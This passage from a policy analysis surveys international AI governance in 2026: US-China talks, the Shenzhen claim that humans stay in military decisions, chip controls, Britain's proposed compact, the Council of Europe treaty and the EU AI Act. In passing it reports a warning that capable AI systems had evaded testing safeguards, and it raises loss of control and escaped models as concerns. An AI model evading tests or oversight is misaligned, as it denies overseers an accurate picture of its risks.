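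Washington can also share only the incidents it knows about, and without Biden's reporting rule it might learn of them late. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that his state could move first while federal cooperation went slowly. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to state officials. But the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so California could supply reports and build some trust, while any agreement with China would have to come from Washington.

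### The November agenda

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in a speech in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected each government to share the methods it had found to work best for testing advanced models ahead of release, and for making sure that people stay in charge of the technology.

Any later limit would depend on shared test methods, because two governments cannot agree to hold back models above some level of danger unless they measure danger in the same way. Sharing tests carries a risk, since a good test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack reveals which steps the testers consider hardest. Officials could probably share the general method and withhold the questions. Gilad Abiri, in a commentary for the Chinese magazine Caixin (2026), argued that the talks should next address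 what developers must do before they release a system. That would be the first item in these talks to place a burden on companies.

There is no public sign that the November session took place. A caption to Abiri's article, dated 24 November, still described it as due that month, and the Chinese readout of the Shenzhen summit does not mention it. The officials may have met without announcing it. Washington could also count the leaders' conversation as the exchange due "by November", although that would be generous, since they also had to discuss Taiwan, trade and drugs.

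### The Shenzhen claim about military AI

Trump and Xi met on 19 November on the sidelines of a Pacific summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later said that no major operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

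The Chinese readout from Xinhua (2026) contains no such agreement. In it Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". China had used the same words in its 2023 Initiative, addressed to research organisations, and here they appear among Xi's own remarks. The points that the readout attributes to both leaders are that the meeting was constructive and that they would draw up an action plan for the relationship. It mentions no military use of AI. (Trump, in the Chinese version, proposes cooperation on "super intelligence", while Xi speaks of AI.)

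| | Lima, November 2024 | Bessent on Shenzhen | Xi in the Shenzhen readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions", or only "major military actions" | AI in general |
| Role for humans | Control | Involvement | Control |
| Source | Both governments' readouts | A US official on television | China's readout |

Bessent's version covers far more than the Lima sentence because it includes conventional war, but it requires less of the humans, who need only be involved. A general who approves an offensive in the morning has been involved in it, even if drones choose every target that afternoon. Bessent also moved between military decisions and major military actions in the same sentence. The first category is far broader, since it includes automatically firing a naval gun at incoming missiles, which nobody would call a major military action.

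Xi may have agreed even though the Chinese readout does not mention it. After Lima, Beijing left lines it had accepted out of its main readout and put them in a second text. But the American wording from Lima was also in writing, while the public evidence for an agreement this time is one cabinet member's recollection. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. It is safest to describe the understanding as a claimed political commitment that China has not confirmed in its readout.

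### Autonomous weapons and the military AI summits

Both governments' records make the narrow version of the claim more believable than the broad one. In November 2025 a UN General Assembly committee passed a resolution urging states to finish the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, with a view to negotiations. It received 156 votes in favor. The United States, which had supported similar resolutions under Biden, voted against it, and China abstained.

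China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. The ban would cover very little, because China's definition includes only weapons that operate without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. An army has little reason to want a weapon it cannot switch off. China would also remain free to develop such weapons, because the ban would apply only to their use.

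The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That allows a weapon to select and attack targets by itself once a commander has judged the circumstances suitable. Neither military would therefore have to change anything to promise that a human will order each major operation, but a promise covering every military decision would rule out systems that both want.

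Both countries endorsed the call to action at the first international summit on responsible military AI, held in The Hague in 2023. At the Seoul summit in September 2024, about 60 governments, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding blueprint that covered human control of nuclear decisions, but China declined. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, nine months before Shenzhen, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text, which was also non-binding. Neither the United States nor China signed. A private understanding between two leaders may have been easier for both governments to accept, as it perhaps was in Lima.

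### Chip controls on the day of the summit

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced further restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Earlier controls had dealt mainly with shipments, so a Chinese laboratory that could not import certain Nvidia chips could still rent them in a foreign data centre. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the leaders met in Shenzhen.

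This American regulation restricts Chinese developers more than anything the two governments have agreed with each other. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost remote access entirely. The rule has legal force and officials to enforce it, but it constrains only one side, and China has long objected to such controls.

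The controls are also the most valuable thing Washington could offer in exchange for verified limits on frontier models, but Greer kept them out of the talks. That is understandable if the aim is to stay ahead, since a concession on chips is hard to reverse. But the offer may lose value over time. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own. He thought they were probably many years behind. If he is wrong, the United States will have less to trade and will know less about who is training large models, because using a Chinese chip does not require a US licence.

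### Are small steps worth taking?

Some former US officials see the talks as useful to Washington even if they never lead to limits. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that they believe safety talks give the United States insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably hopes to learn the same about American laboratories. Each side will be careful about what it reveals, but even a refusal to answer a question can be informative.

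Kelly and colleagues argue for regular contact before the first AI crisis. Past crises suggest that a telephone line is of little use without such contact. In February 2023, after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked for a secure call and his Chinese counterpart declined. The September texts don't require either side to answer a call. Officials who already meet every few months might be more willing to answer, though an escaped model could embarrass Beijing as the balloon did.

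The slow pace of the talks is a serious objection. Twenty-eight months passed between the Geneva and New York meetings, and AI companies release new models several times in such a period. Two months after the presidents agreed to the channel, it still had no public rules. Dialogue may also take the place of limits, because a president who does not want guardrails can point to it when asked for them.

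Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. This sequence gives limited support to the case for small steps, because the two governments had been negotiating on tests since 1958 and seismographs could already detect many explosions from abroad. Bessent's exchange on testing methods is the part of the present agenda most like that earlier technical work, so it matters more than the channel for any future treaty. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

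## 2023 to 2026: the United Kingdom and the European Union

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States at the Miami summit, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the year to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The European Union already has an AI law that applies to foreign companies selling in Europe. But most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so neither Britain nor the EU can limit them the way their own governments could.

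### The Bletchley Declaration

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, two days after Biden's executive order and two weeks after Xi announced his Initiative. China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology. Friends of Europe's *AI regulation* called his presence the most unusual feature of a mostly Western event. The United States, China, Britain, the EU and 25 other countries signed a joint declaration, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank.

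*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) states that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and its signatories promised to study the risks together. They affirmed that frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, including through testing, and they "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to measure and control dangerous capabilities. The declaration is a political commitment without limits or verification, and it leaves each government free to write its own rules or none. It matters mainly because the United States and China both signed it.

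That unity did not carry over to 2 November, when a smaller group at Bletchley discussed how governments and companies should work together on safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not China. Bessent returned to the subject in November 2026, when he proposed exchanging test methods with Beijing.

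### From safety to security

Days before the summit, Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to monitor the technology and share its findings worldwide. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) predicted that the summit and the institute would not produce an international regulatory framework, but could be first steps toward one.

In February 2025, three days after Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and serious crime, and would not address bias or free speech. The new name was probably also more welcome in Washington, where Vance had little patience for talk of safety. The institute's work changed less than the new name suggested, because it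 kept working on loss of control. It wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026 that AI "capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it remained highly uncertain about this.

Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Ministers first expected a bill within about a year, but in 2025 they postponed it in favour of a broader one, which did not arrive either. In December 2025 more than 100 MPs and peers backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Nine months later the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told a Commons committee only that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks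 they should address.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI, including the lack of any legal power to see a model before release, require incident reports or halt deployment. The Security Institute tests models with companies' permission. The committee recommended several kinds of domestic law and an international convention on AI safety, and called for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention in 2027.

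### The Manchester Compact

Burnham had pitched Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement in September, as Stanciuc reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). He gave the plan some content on 30 November, when he told senior MPs that AI companies might be approaching the point where AI improves itself with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for governments to agree on:

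- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third would be the start of verification. The prime minister suggested that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript published by the committee's chair (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). An inspector inside a lab could see how it uses a model before release, which someone testing the finished product cannot. But Burnham called the four points "the start of a conversation about global guardrails" and did not say whether the compact would be a treaty. The G20 works by consensus and normally issues political commitments, so a treaty would probably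 need separate negotiations.

*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government has put an international agreement ahead of legislation at home. Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds said on 6 December that this was because Britain could lose access to the best models if it regulated frontier AI by law. He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that no country could pass such a law alone. Officials also worried that a new regulator could cause the Security Institute to lose its early access to American models. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

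Reynolds's fear is reasonable for a market of Britain's size, but British courts do not enforce a treaty until Parliament has put it into domestic law. A binding version of Burnham's third guardrail would therefore need much the same law that Reynolds rejects. He could answer that the treaty should come first, because a company is less likely to abandon Britain over a rule that every large market shares. The government's conduct is less consistent than either man's argument. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad powers to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

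### The Framework Convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, in May 2024. The Council's members negotiated the text with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. China took no part. Britain, the United States and the EU were among the first ten to sign on 5 September 2024 (Eunews, 2024).

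The treaty is not in force. It takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a Council of Europe member and none of its 27 states has signed separately, so unless more countries sign, the three members would have to come from the 15 that already have, which include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Burnham could bring the treaty closer to taking effect by ratifying it.

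The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires parties to ensure that AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For other companies, each party chooses between applying the treaty's principles directly and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through its AI Act, so ratification adds few new duties for companies in the EU.

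The exemptions matter more for frontier AI. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. A laboratory could therefore train a model of any size without breaching the treaty. The closest provision to a limit requires each party to assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban, and leaves the decision to that party. Parties must report to each other on what they have done, but no inspector checks the reports.

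The United States and some allies pressed for this convention to cover only public bodies. Partly to keep Washington in, the negotiators weakened the text by letting each party choose how to cover private companies, and Biden's government signed it. Trump's administration has not ratified the convention, but the Dutch database records no withdrawal of the American signature. Given what Kratsios has said about global governance, ratification under Trump looks very unlikely.

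### How the AI Act reaches foreign developers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does more to constrain frontier companies than the Framework Convention does. It applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. All developers of these models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

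The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order, poses such a risk. Developers must test these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. These powers allow the Commission to verify compliance, which no text agreed between the United States and China provides for.

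In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. That year's delays did not affect the duties on general-purpose models.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce those duties with fines |
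| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models on sale before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Most high-risk uses (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI inside regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The EU passed the AI Act alone, as a condition for selling in its market, so the Act is not a treaty. It places no obligations on the US or Chinese governments, and the EU can loosen it without asking them, as the delays show. It also leaves gaps that a treaty might fill. The Act does not cap the size of models, it exempts military and national security uses, and a developer has no duties for a model it never offers in Europe.

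The EU's AI Act is evidence against the strong form of Reynolds's claim. The EU passed such a law, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still sell there and signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply with it. But the EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 70 million, so a company would lose far more by leaving the EU than by leaving Britain.

### What Europe wants from the rest of the world

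EU leaders have recently called for action beyond the EU's own law. In September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called on Europe to "pace the frontier" and said she would bring the leading American laboratories together to discuss the risks (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions*). In the same speech, she said that Europe does not need to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. Slowing AI development is less of a burden on Europe when the companies that have to slow down are foreign, and officials in Washington will have noticed this.

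Five days later she joined leaders and ministers from 21 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, in a joint appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned that capable systems had recently got around testing safeguards. The signatories wanted mandatory testing before release and enough access for outside experts to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

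That goes further than anything Washington or Beijing has proposed, but the appeal is not binding and only asks states to consider the new body. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. France published a separate text in November, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government classed as a diplomatic statement.

EU institutions appear to have taken no formal public position on either of the two Chinese-backed channels, WAICO and the US-China AI dialogue.

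### A treaty without Washington and Beijing

Britain and the EU might be able to begin anyway, and their best argument is market access. A treaty among the 21 countries, the EU, Britain, France, Japan and India could require independent testing of any model sold in any of them, whoever built it. No company could easily give up all those customers, which would address much of Reynolds's worry. The American government could still retaliate on its companies' behalf. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American technology firms.

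But a rule tied to sales would miss the danger Burnham described to MPs. If a laboratory uses an unreleased model to build the next one, the risk arises before there is anything to sell. Only a government with jurisdiction over a laboratory's premises can send inspectors in. Britain has jurisdiction over Google DeepMind's London offices, but most of the laboratories are in the United States and China.

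Campaigners for a binding AI treaty often cite the 1997 ban on landmines, which the United States, China and Russia never joined. That ban achieved something without the great powers because its members had mines of their own to destroy, whereas most of the likely members of an AI treaty have no frontier models to give up. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, accepts that Britain can use the G20 to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but argues that it needs the United States and China on board. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very short timetable among the obstacles.

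A better argument for starting early is that a draft would be ready if the two powers changed their minds. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. Nuclear history gives them some support. The International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents in January 1985. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a binding convention on early notification in just five months, and both the United States and the Soviet Union signed it. The convention required states to report accidents that could spread radiation across borders, but it did not limit the reactors they could build.
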